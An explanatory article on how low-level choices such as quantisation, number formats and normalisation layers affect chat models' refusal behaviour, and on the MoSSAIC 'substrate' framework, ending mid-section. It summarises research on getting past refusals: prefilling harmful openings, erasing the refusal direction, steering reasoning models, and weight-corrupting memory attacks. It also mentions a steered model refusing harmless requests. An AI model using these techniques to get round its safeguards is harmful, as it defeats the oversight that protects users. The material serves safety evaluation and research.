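# How low-level implementation choices change the safety behaviour of AI models

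## From a model's weights to a running system

A chat model is a large language model, a program that continues text one piece at a time, which its developer has trained further to answer questions and to decline some of them. On paper, the model is fully described by its architecture, a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running the model also requires software to carry out the operations, chips to run the software, and some way of storing the weights in memory. These lower layers are the model's substrate. Engineers choose them for speed and cost, often long after training, and one model may run on many different combinations.

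Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, then measure how often they do so on just one build, a runnable copy with a given weight format and software. People may use a different build. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a phone or laptop seldom runs the tested version and generally runs a copy that stores each weight in about 4 bits. Third parties make many of these copies with one command, and most people who check them afterwards look only at capability. Quantisation produces these copies by rounding each weight in the original, a 16-bit build, to one of a small set of values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. Published audits disagree on whether the copy still refuses what the original refused.

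### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The software first wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model.

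That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, where *xᵢ* is the vector at position *i*:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention (Attn) lets tokens exchange information by adding to the vector at position *i* a weighted mixture drawn from the positions up to and including *i*. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The two lines above leave out normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size to keep training stable. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang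 and Haghtalab, 2025) includes it in a fuller description of GPT-3. One normalisation layer, called LayerNorm, rescales the input to attention and another rescales the input to the MLP, while the residual stream bypasses both.

After the last layer, the software takes the vector at the final position, normally the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw a token other than the most probable one. Either way, the system appends the token to the text and computes the next one from the longer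 text.

Because of that loop, a different token early in a reply changes the input to every later step. The decision margin is the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. A small numerical disturbance leaves a greedy reply unchanged as long as every margin is larger than the disturbance. At the first token where the margin is too small, the disturbed reply diverges from the original, and the two may never match again.

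### What "the same weights" leaves open

Two people who download the same file of weights can run different computations. Each chooses a number format for the weights and one for the intermediate results. If the weight format uses fewer bits than the one in the file, they also need a quantisation method, which is a rule for rounding the weights. Each multiplication runs through a kernel, a low-level program for one kind of chip, and different kernels may add the same products in a different order. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, so batch size varies with traffic. The computation also depends on the type of chip, the number of chips that share the model, and the memory that holds the weights, where a stored bit can flip.

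Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied only three of these choices: the type of Nvidia graphics chip (two types), the number of chips (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They ran four models under the twelve resulting combinations. They point out that people who evaluate models often overlook such factors and often cannot control them.

Number formats are the easiest of these choices to examine on paper. A floating-point format is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest hold the significant digits, called the mantissa. An integer format stores only whole numbers, which are evenly spaced and must be multiplied by a separate scale to give the weights.

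| Format | Bits | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Largest value | Gap to the next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 8 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| INT8 | 8 | 256 whole numbers | depends on scale | depends on scale |
| INT4 | 4 | 16 whole numbers | depends on scale | depends on scale |

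BF16, a common format for published weights, has three fewer bits of precision than FP16 but the same range as FP32. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, both 16-bit formats store 1.00012 as exactly 1, while FP32 stores it correctly to seven decimal places.

BF16 rounding is coarse enough to change a word in a model's answer. Yuan and colleagues list the most likely next tokens at a point where two BF16 answers to the same question diverge. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" is just ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores, which is also the spacing between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them could close the gap.

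### Rounding weights in groups

Four bits can represent only sixteen values, and no fixed set of sixteen would suit a matrix that holds both tiny and large weights. Quantisation software therefore splits the matrix into small groups of neighbouring weights and quantises each group separately. MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, stores a scale (the step between levels) and a bias (an offset) for each group, and a code of a few bits for each weight.

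For example, a group might contain the four weights -0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45, which span 0.75. Sixteen levels have fifteen gaps between them, so they lie 0.05 apart, at -0.30, -0.25, -0.20 and so on up to 0.45. Three of the weights fall exactly on a level. The fourth, 0.12, lies between 0.10 and 0.15, and the software stores the code for the nearer one, 0.10. The rounding error, which is the stored value minus the original weight, is -0.02. With eight bits there would be 256 levels about 0.003 apart, and the error would shrink to less than 0.001.

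If an outlier of 2.70 replaces 0.45, the span grows to 3.00 and the step to 0.20, so 0.05 and 0.12 both round to 0.10 and the difference between them is lost. Smaller groups limit this effect, but every group needs its own scale and bias. MLX usually uses groups of 64, so if scale and bias take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight. This is why Kaya gives 4.50 and 8.50 bits per weight for "4-bit" and "8-bit" builds. Groups of 32 raise the 4-bit figure to 5.00. A model with 8 billion weights takes 4.5 gigabytes at 4.50 bits per weight, compared with 16 gigabytes in BF16.

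The levels need not be evenly spaced. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, puts more of them near zero, and software such as Emily, a numerical library that supports MLX's formats, decodes each weight from a table of sixteen entries. A method also doesn't have to pick the nearest level. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the stored values, and the GGUF files common on laptops have several rounding schemes of their own. Two builds can therefore have the same number of bits per weight but different rounding errors throughout.

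Kaya compared the size of the 4-bit rounding error in each weight matrix with the size of the matrix itself, measuring both as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The median ratio was about 9% in two small models. The rounded copy still writes fluent, mostly correct text, but this is an empirical fact about large networks and doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour will be preserved.

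### How a refusal test works

A refusal test consists of a set of prompts, the model's replies, a judge that labels each reply, and a rate calculated from the labels. A typical test, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), uses the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark, which cover eleven categories. GPT-4 labels each reply as safe or harmful, and the paper calls the harmful share the harmfulness rate. The paper also tests jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It calls the harmful share under these attacks the attack success rate. Since a model that refused everything would score perfectly, careful researchers also include harmless prompts and count how many the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), for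 instance, uses 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones.

The judge is the weakest part. The simplest kind looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used one, but it cannot tell whether a reply contains anything harmful, so they added a second judge, a model trained to detect harmful content. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) checked both kinds against human labels on 50 replies from a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer. Phrase matching was right 68% of the time and recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier was right 86% of the time. Ri and colleagues use four classifiers and count a refusal when at least three agree.

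Even a capable judge can miss many harmful replies. In one of Kaya's tests, on replies whose opening words Kaya had supplied, a 14-billion-weight judge found harmful content in 21.1% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. Kaya read the replies too and found harmful content in 38.3%. Much of the gap came from a limit of 128 tokens per reply, which cut off many answers just as they were beginning to comply. Kaya counted those as harmful, and the judge tended not to. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparing two builds using the same prompts, judge and length limit is much safer, though the judge's errors may not cancel out entirely.

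Such a comparison produces two easily confused numbers, churn (the share of prompts whose label differs) and net shift (the change in the refusal rate). Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts through an original model and a quantised copy, and the copy answers eight requests that the original refused and refuses eight that the original answered. Churn is 16% and net shift is zero. If the sixteen changes had split 12 to 4, churn would still be 16%, but the refusal rate would have moved by 8 percentage points. Even that would be weak evidence of a real change, because sixteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

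Kaya found that converting three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to 8-bit changed many individual replies but caused no clear shift in the overall rates. Running an original twice gave identical text, so the software added no randomness. The 8-bit copies reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the originals' replies token for token, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Yet the overall rates moved by about one point at most, which is within sampling error. Kaya attributes the changed labels to narrow decision margins. Many of these replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a slight change to an early token could tip them either way. A handful of prompts that flip after quantisation is therefore no evidence that the copy has become less safe overall, although people who send those prompts are still affected.

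### Refusal and the first few tokens

Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. On the harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, 96.1% of replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of replies from Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues argue that whether a model refuses depends mostly on these opening words, and they tested the idea in two complementary ways.

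Qi and colleagues started with base models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the opening of a refusal for the model to continue, a technique called prefilling. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". They then prefilled the safety-trained models with the opening of a harmful answer. As the number of prefilled tokens grew, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the next-token probabilities of trained and base models at each position in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

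They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to training. People don't write example refusals that begin with half a harmful answer. Later training rewards the model for its own replies to harmful requests, which by then nearly always begin with a refusal, so it gets almost no training in stopping midway. When two first tokens are almost equally likely, the small disturbance from changing the model's number format could therefore decide the whole reply.

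Prefilling also weakens refusal in newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in open models including OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. The size of the effect varies. With eight prefilled tokens, Kaya's three original models produced harmful content for 18.0%, 30.6% and 10.5% of requests, compared with 1.6%, 6.4% and 0.4% with none, although the judge used there undercounts harmful content. Training can reduce the effect. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%.

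Two results complicate the idea that a model's first words decide whether it refuses. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens in. The model therefore still carries information that the reply is harmful but doesn't act on it during ordinary generation. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at the first token of the chain of thought. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, while a classifier given the token's text instead did little better than chance. In these models, then, much of the outcome is settled before any visible word, and the opening phrase reflects that outcome more than it causes it.

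### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for that internal state directly. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged the residual stream over each set at the template markers that follow the instruction. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate direction for every layer and marker, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. To erase this refusal direction, they removed from every activation *x* its component along the unit vector *r̂*:

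x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Erasing the direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answer many of them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The effect of the erasure also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On a different benchmark, Llama-2-7B with the direction erased complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it.

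Later work has kept the basic result but found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several that work independently, as well as cones of directions that all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The directions differed clearly, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. Erasing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of the refusals made on other grounds.

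Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model's representation of moral content formed early and survived safety training, whereas the refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. In reasoning models, the chain of thought also affects refusal. Yang and colleagues steered one such model away from refusal on 100 requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 39% when its original chain of thought was held fixed, and with 94% when it could write a new one.

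The refusal direction turned out to be a poor guide to how a quantised copy will behave, though Kaya began by suspecting that rounding could easily upset such a narrow control. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding pushed the activations away from refusal in two tests. The copy complied more often than the original in one test, but its behaviour showed no significant change in the other, where the activations moved further.

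## What a substrate is, and when two copies count as the same model

Whether a quantised copy is still "the same model" depends on what has to match. Kaya's 8-bit copies seldom produced exactly the same text as the originals, but their overall refusal rates were almost the same. They therefore count as the same model for someone who needs a stable refusal rate, but not for someone who needs identical text. A small group of AI safety researchers proposed the concept of a substrate partly to make such comparisons precise.

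### From MoSSAIC to a definition

The concept comes from a paper and a four-part sequence of posts, *Management of Substrate-sensitive ai capabilities (MoSSAIC)*. Matthew Farr, the paper's lead author, describes its history in a funding request on the grants site Manifund, *retroactive funding for developing new substrate flexible risk threat model*. He began the work at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and presented a first version, written with Chris Pang, at the Tokyo AI Safety Conference in 2025. Aditya Prasad was the main co-author of an expanded version for the proceedings of Odyssey, another 2025 meeting. Most of the authors belong to a group called Groundless.

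Their original target was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal parts. They argue that this research depends on the assumptions that networks will keep roughly the same structure as they become more capable, and that this structure will continue to predict behaviour. Either assumption could fail. Developers might spread a model's work across tools and external memory, a new architecture might replace the transformer, or an AI system might modify itself. In each case the system does the same task on a different substrate, and the old methods of analysis may no longer apply.

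The group informally defines a substrate as the programmable environment in which a system runs, or the layer of abstraction that one doesn't have to think about. A researcher who studies weights takes the architecture for granted. The programmer who implements the architecture takes the numerical library for granted, and the library's developers take the chip for granted.

Sometimes the neglected layer matters. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to configure a programmable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the circuit had no connection to the path between input and output, yet the circuit failed without them. They affected neighbouring parts electromagnetically, which a diagram of the digital logic would not show.

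MoSSAIC relates its idea of a substrate to a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr described information-processing systems at three levels, with a cash register as an example. The computational level is what the register does, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it adds, for instance in base 10 or binary, and the implementation level is the gears. Substrate covers the algorithmic and implementation levels. For a language model, the task is next-token prediction, and the transformer architecture and the chips are both substrate.

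That is much broader than number formats and memory chips. In 2026 a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published three posts that brought the concept closer to such low-level details. The posts give a formal definition and case studies of LayerNorm, bit flips in quantised weights, and GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of graphics chips.

In the philosophy of mind, "substrate independence" is the view that a mind could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. MoSSAIC addresses a different question, which is what measured properties of a system survive a change in how it runs, and answering it requires no view on minds.

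### The four parts of the definition

The posts define a substrate as a list of four things, which can be written

S = (L, ⟦·⟧, R, O)

and they introduce the parts with the example of a bank customer who can send €500 through a website, by telephone or by cheque.

| Part | What it specifies | Bank transfer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, L | The expressions the system accepts | Form entries, spoken words, ink on a cheque | The prompt's tokens, together with the weights |
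| Semantics map, ⟦·⟧ | The abstract behaviour that each expression produces | The processing that changes the two balances | The computation of next-token probabilities |
| Resource profile, R | Costs and limits | Time, fees, staffing, error rates | Time, memory, energy, numerical precision |
| Observable interface, O | The part of the behaviour that an observer can see | A web log, a call reference, a cheque image | Replies to test prompts, or internal activations |

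The semantics map sends each expression to a member of B, a space of abstract behaviours that the user of the definition chooses. For ordinary programs, B might contain functions from inputs to outputs, so a Python sorting program and a C++ one can have the same behaviour even though their code and speed differ. For a language model, B might contain rules that assign probabilities to the next token, or policies for deciding what to do.

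A full run from an input *x* to a recorded result *y* has four steps:

y = decode(observe(⟦encode(x)⟧))

In the lock-picking example, encoding wraps the question in the chat template and splits it into tokens. The semantics map turns the tokens and weights into a behaviour. The interface exposes some of that behaviour, perhaps the first 128 tokens of a reply. Decoding turns that visible part into a result, such as a judge's label of "refused".

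The observation step matters most for safety testing, and the posts illustrate it with two scenarios. In the first, a model fails to refuse certain requests, but the evaluator's benchmark contains none of them, so the results don't show the failure. In the second, a researcher adds those requests and the failure appears. The model behaves the same way in both, and only the interface changes. Kaya's length limit had a similar effect because it cut off many replies before the judge could recognise them as harmful.

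Both scenarios describe a familiar weakness of benchmarks, and neither involves a second build. Quantisation raises a different problem, because the copy may behave differently from the original even when the evaluator uses the same prompts and judge. The definition separates these two problems. A longer list of prompts can reveal a failure that the old list missed, but running it only on the original provides no direct evidence about the copy.

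### Two networks that add modulo 59

The posts' main worked example comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition. Each network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. One network was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention, meaning it gave every token the same weight whatever the input. Both learned to answer every question correctly.

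Both also learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *a* has coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2πk/59. The standard transformer then adds the two angles, much as a clock face turns 10 o'clock plus three hours into 1 o'clock. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. For each candidate answer *c*, this "Clock" method gives the score, or logit,

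Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder.

The network with constant attention takes the average of the two points instead. The midpoint falls inside the circle, and all pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in, hence the name "Pizza". Absolute values are enough for this, and a network's ordinary layers compute them easily. The score becomes

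Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a circle with *k* = 1, this distance is 1 when the two numbers are equal but only about 0.03 for 0 and 29, which lie almost opposite each other. For such pairs, the correct answer still scores highest, but only by a tiny margin. Adding up scores from several circles helps the network make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

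Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference between the two networks by removing circles from each. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The Clock network still scored 100% with three, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. They also measured how much the difference between the inputs determines the correct answer's score in the intact networks, on a scale from 0 (completely) to 1 (not at all). The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

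Whether these two networks count as the same model depends on what B contains. Their behaviour is identical if B contains functions from pairs of numbers to answers, but not if it contains functions from pairs to lists of 59 scores. This choice matters in practice because scores determine decision margins. An evaluator who sees only answers would find no difference between the networks, yet removing some circles harms one much more than the other. A numerical disturbance might also harm them unequally, although Zhong and colleagues did not test rounding.

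The networks in this example differ in their attention mechanisms and trained weights, not just their low-level implementation. The example shows that networks can compute the same answers in different ways, but it provides no evidence about what happens in deployment when an engineer moves one set of weights to another format or chip.

Later work also disputes how different the computations are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed a Pizza and a Clock network released by Zhong's team in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped the neurons after the attention layer by frequency and examined how each group's inputs varied across all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed nearly the same disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. As a control, they trained a network that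 receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations. Capturing the variation in that network took four dimensions, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring. They conclude that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already described both as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, neurons of one frequency narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on one circle, rather than to numbers that share an exact remainder. A handful of frequencies is enough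 to identify the right number.

The disagreement is partly about which description to use. Zhong and colleagues compared output scores and how they respond to changes in the input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the geometry of neurons in an earlier layer. Two networks can differ on the first measure and match on the second. The AI Safety Camp posts acknowledge that the answer depends on B, but their example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because researchers who look inside the networks disagree on whether the algorithms differ.

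### Measuring how similar two substrates are

The posts also propose a similarity score for two substrates. The score compares the sets of all behaviours that each substrate can produce from any input. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. The Clock and Pizza networks score 1 if behaviours are defined as answer functions and 0 if they are defined as score functions.

The standard formula with these properties is intersection over union, which divides the number of behaviours that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

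J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The posts warn that their measure does not always satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two things is never greater than the distance by way of a third. They point out that two substrates can each resemble a third without resembling each other. That is true, but it doesn't break the rule when similarity is measured by intersection over union (J) and distance is 1 − J. For example, if A = {1}, B = {2} and C = {1, 2}, then A and B are each at distance ½ from C. The direct distance between A and B is 1, which is no greater than the distance by way of C, ½ + ½.

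We can prove the rule for all non-empty finite sets by shuffling all the behaviours into a random order and noting which member of each set comes first. The probability that A and B have different first members is exactly 1 − J(A, B). Whenever they differ, C's first member must differ from at least one of them, so this probability cannot exceed the sum of the corresponding probabilities for A and C and for C and B. The warning would be correct for the related Dice coefficient, which divides twice the number of shared members by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In the same example, the Dice distance from C is ⅓ for both A and B, but the distance between A and B is still 1.

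More seriously, sets of behaviours are a poor way to compare two builds of a chat model. If a behaviour is the complete function from prompts to replies, each build has only one, and the similarity can only be 0 or 1. A copy that changes one reply in a million then scores 0, the same as a copy that has lost all its safety training.

Treating each output as a behaviour creates the opposite problem, because a set doesn't record which input led to which output. A network that subtracts modulo 59 produces the same 59 numbers as one that adds. A model that refuses every harmless request and answers every harmful one produces the same two labels as a model that does the reverse. Both pairs would score a perfect 1. Churn is more useful because it compares the builds prompt by prompt and can take any value from 0% to 100%.

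### Does the concept do any work?

The four-part definition does not predict the size of an effect. It includes numerical precision, but an engineer cannot use it to work out whether 8-bit weights will change a refusal rate by one point or by twenty, or which models are most at risk. The posts aim to provide vocabulary, on the grounds that people cannot design a test for a gap they have no name for, and they present the similarity measure as a proposal with open questions. That is reasonable for a first step, but the vocabulary's value then depends on whether it leads people to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and the posts report no such test.

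A sceptic could add that the case studies share little except the word "substrate". LayerNorm rescales activations as part of the model's normal computation, whereas in the memory attacks an adversary corrupts stored weights. Ordinary rounding is different again, because nobody aims it at any particular behaviour. The remedies also differ, since error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit but does nothing about coarse quantisation.

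Proponents would reply that the cases share a structure even though their mechanisms differ. In each, someone establishes a property at one level, such as how often a model refuses, and that property depends on a lower-level choice that the tester did not record. Often another person makes that choice and can change it later without telling anyone. For quantisation and memory chips, this describes a real weakness in how people transfer safety results from one system to another. It supports a modest conclusion about record-keeping and retesting, which careful engineers might reach without the formal framework. The shared structure gives no reason to expect that a finding about memory chips will help predict the effect of rounding.

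### Where the model ends and the substrate begins

The boundary between model and substrate also depends on the observer, so the claim that safety "depends on the substrate" has no definite meaning until someone says where the boundary lies. MoSSAIC deliberately defines a substrate relative to whatever system is under study, and allows the same analysis to repeat at each level down to the hardware. It treats the question "substrate of what?" as useful because answering it requires a researcher to list what an experiment holds fixed. Three hard cases show how well the formal definition handles that question.

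One is the posts' own example of a network that runs in both FP32 and BF16. The posts put numerical precision in the resource profile and keep it strictly separate from the semantics map. Yet rounding can change the next-token probabilities, which are the behaviour the map is supposed to give. This happened in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where "know" and "have" swapped places. If the map describes arithmetic without rounding, both builds have the same behaviour and the pipeline cannot explain why their replies differ. If it describes the arithmetic the chip performs, it already includes the effect of precision. The second reading suits safety testing better, because users receive the rounded result. The resource profile then helps to explain a difference in behaviour but isn't an independent part of the description.

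The definition of a substrate leaves out the chat template. Changing the template doesn't alter the weights, the precision, the chip or the set of token sequences that the model accepts. It changes the encoding step, which belongs to the pipeline but is not one of the four parts of the definition. Two systems could therefore have the same substrate by this definition and still refuse at different rates. Template markers can affect refusal, since Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker for the assistant's turn into a harmful reply. A practical record of a deployed system needs to include the template, even if it isn't counted as part of the substrate.

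The placement of normalisation layers is the hardest case. A designer can normalise a vector before each layer's computation (pre-norm) or after adding the layer's output to the residual stream (post-norm). Many engineers would call this choice architecture, but MoSSAIC's broad definition counts it as substrate, along with the rest of the transformer. An engineer who rounds the weights or switches kernels is trying to reproduce the original function as closely as the hardware allows, and any difference in behaviour is an approximation error. Moving the normalisation layers, by contrast, changes the function even in exact arithmetic, and the developer normally has to train new weights to suit it. The result is a second model, and a comparison between the two has to account for every difference that the new training introduced.

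## Normalisation layers: where they sit and what they change

LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the two common kinds of normalisation layer, both divide a vector by a measure of its size. For a vector *x* with *d* entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, σ:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √( Σ(xᵢ − μ)²/d + ε )

Training sets the scale γ and the shift β, which have one value for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The small positive constant ε keeps σ above zero. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean and usually has no shift:

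RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √( Σxᵢ²/d + ε )

With every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) by subtracting the mean, 4, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.24. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, about 4.58, which gives (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Doubling the vector would leave both results the same, apart from a tiny effect of ε. The next operation therefore receives information about the vector's direction but almost none about its length.

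### Three placements

If *x* is the residual stream and F is either of a layer's two blocks, attention or the MLP, the three main placements are:

- Post-norm: y = Norm(x + F(x))
- Pre-norm: y = x + F(Norm(x))
- Peri-LN: y = x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, while GPT-3 and Llama 3 use pre-norm. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the third layout its name ("peri" means "around"). The open model families Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 had already adopted versions of it without much explanation. The full Peri-LN recipe also normalises the embeddings entering the first layer and the vectors leaving the last one.

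The placements differ in how they handle a large value produced by a block. Under pre-norm, the value is added to the residual stream at full size and stays there, because nothing rescales the stream itself until the end of the network. Post-norm rescales the whole stream after every block. Peri-LN limits the size of each block's addition without rescaling the stream itself.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion weights, not counting embeddings, on 30 billion tokens each. They trained each combination of size and placement with five random seeds, then measured the residual stream on 1,000 text samples.

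| | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the stream from layer to layer, after training | Roughly constant | Grows exponentially | Grows roughly linearly |
| Runs that diverged, out of 15 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average benchmark score at 3.2 billion weights | 46.45 | 56.69 | 58.56 |

The exponential growth under pre-norm appears only with training. In a freshly initialised pre-norm model, the variance grows about linearly with depth, and earlier studies had mostly looked at that stage. In a 64-block model with a starting variance of 1, adding 1 at each block would give a final variance of 65, while multiplying by 1.2 at each block would give about 117,000.

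The same paper attributes the unstable runs to spikes in the gradient. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with that weight. For the last matrix of a pre-norm MLP, the gradient is proportional to *h*, the activations that enter the matrix, so when *h* spikes, the gradient does too. Under Peri-LN, the gradient cannot exceed a constant times ‖h‖/‖a‖, where *a* is the MLP's output. A spike in *h* usually enlarges *a* as well, which limits the ratio's growth. Post-norm has ‖x + a‖ in the denominator instead, where *x* is the residual stream entering the MLP, so a large *x* can shrink the gradient until the model barely learns.

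The pre-norm benchmark score at the largest model size averages only two runs, because the other three diverged. Kim's team used the learning rate that suited pre-norm best for both pre-norm and Peri-LN, and searched separately for a good post-norm rate, so the choice of learning rate doesn't explain pre-norm's poor results. A longer warm-up period didn't reduce the gradient spikes. But developers do train far larger pre-norm models successfully, so the placement makes training less stable, not impossible.

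Numerical stability is harder to judge from these experiments. The paper lists overflow, where a number is too large for its format, as a risk of pre-norm, but doesn't report how often it happened. The risk is greater in FP16 than in BF16, which has a much wider range. But BF16 rounds more coarsely, which becomes a problem at large values. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring BF16 values are 4 apart, so if a block adds 1 to a residual stream entry of 600, the stored result is still 600. Small contributions from later layers can therefore be lost when activations are large. Large activations also make a model harder to quantise.

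These results concern training and general ability. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of good answers to instructions, but scored them on the same five tests of common sense and science knowledge. They did not test refusals or jailbreaks.

### Why a pre-norm block can produce any output

A mathematical result connects normalisation to safety more directly. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a pre-norm block is surjective, which means that for every possible output vector there is some input that produces it. More exactly, let *f* be any continuous function from vectors of length *d* to vectors of length *d*, and let

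g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

For any target vector *y*, there is an input *x\** such that g(x\*) = y.

Their formula omits ε for simplicity, but the proof is easier to follow with it, because the argument needs LayerNorm to be continuous everywhere and without ε it jumps at zero. For example, the vector (t, −t) normalises to (1, −1) for every positive *t* and to (−1, 1) for every negative *t*. Adding ε to the denominator makes the output pass smoothly through zero.

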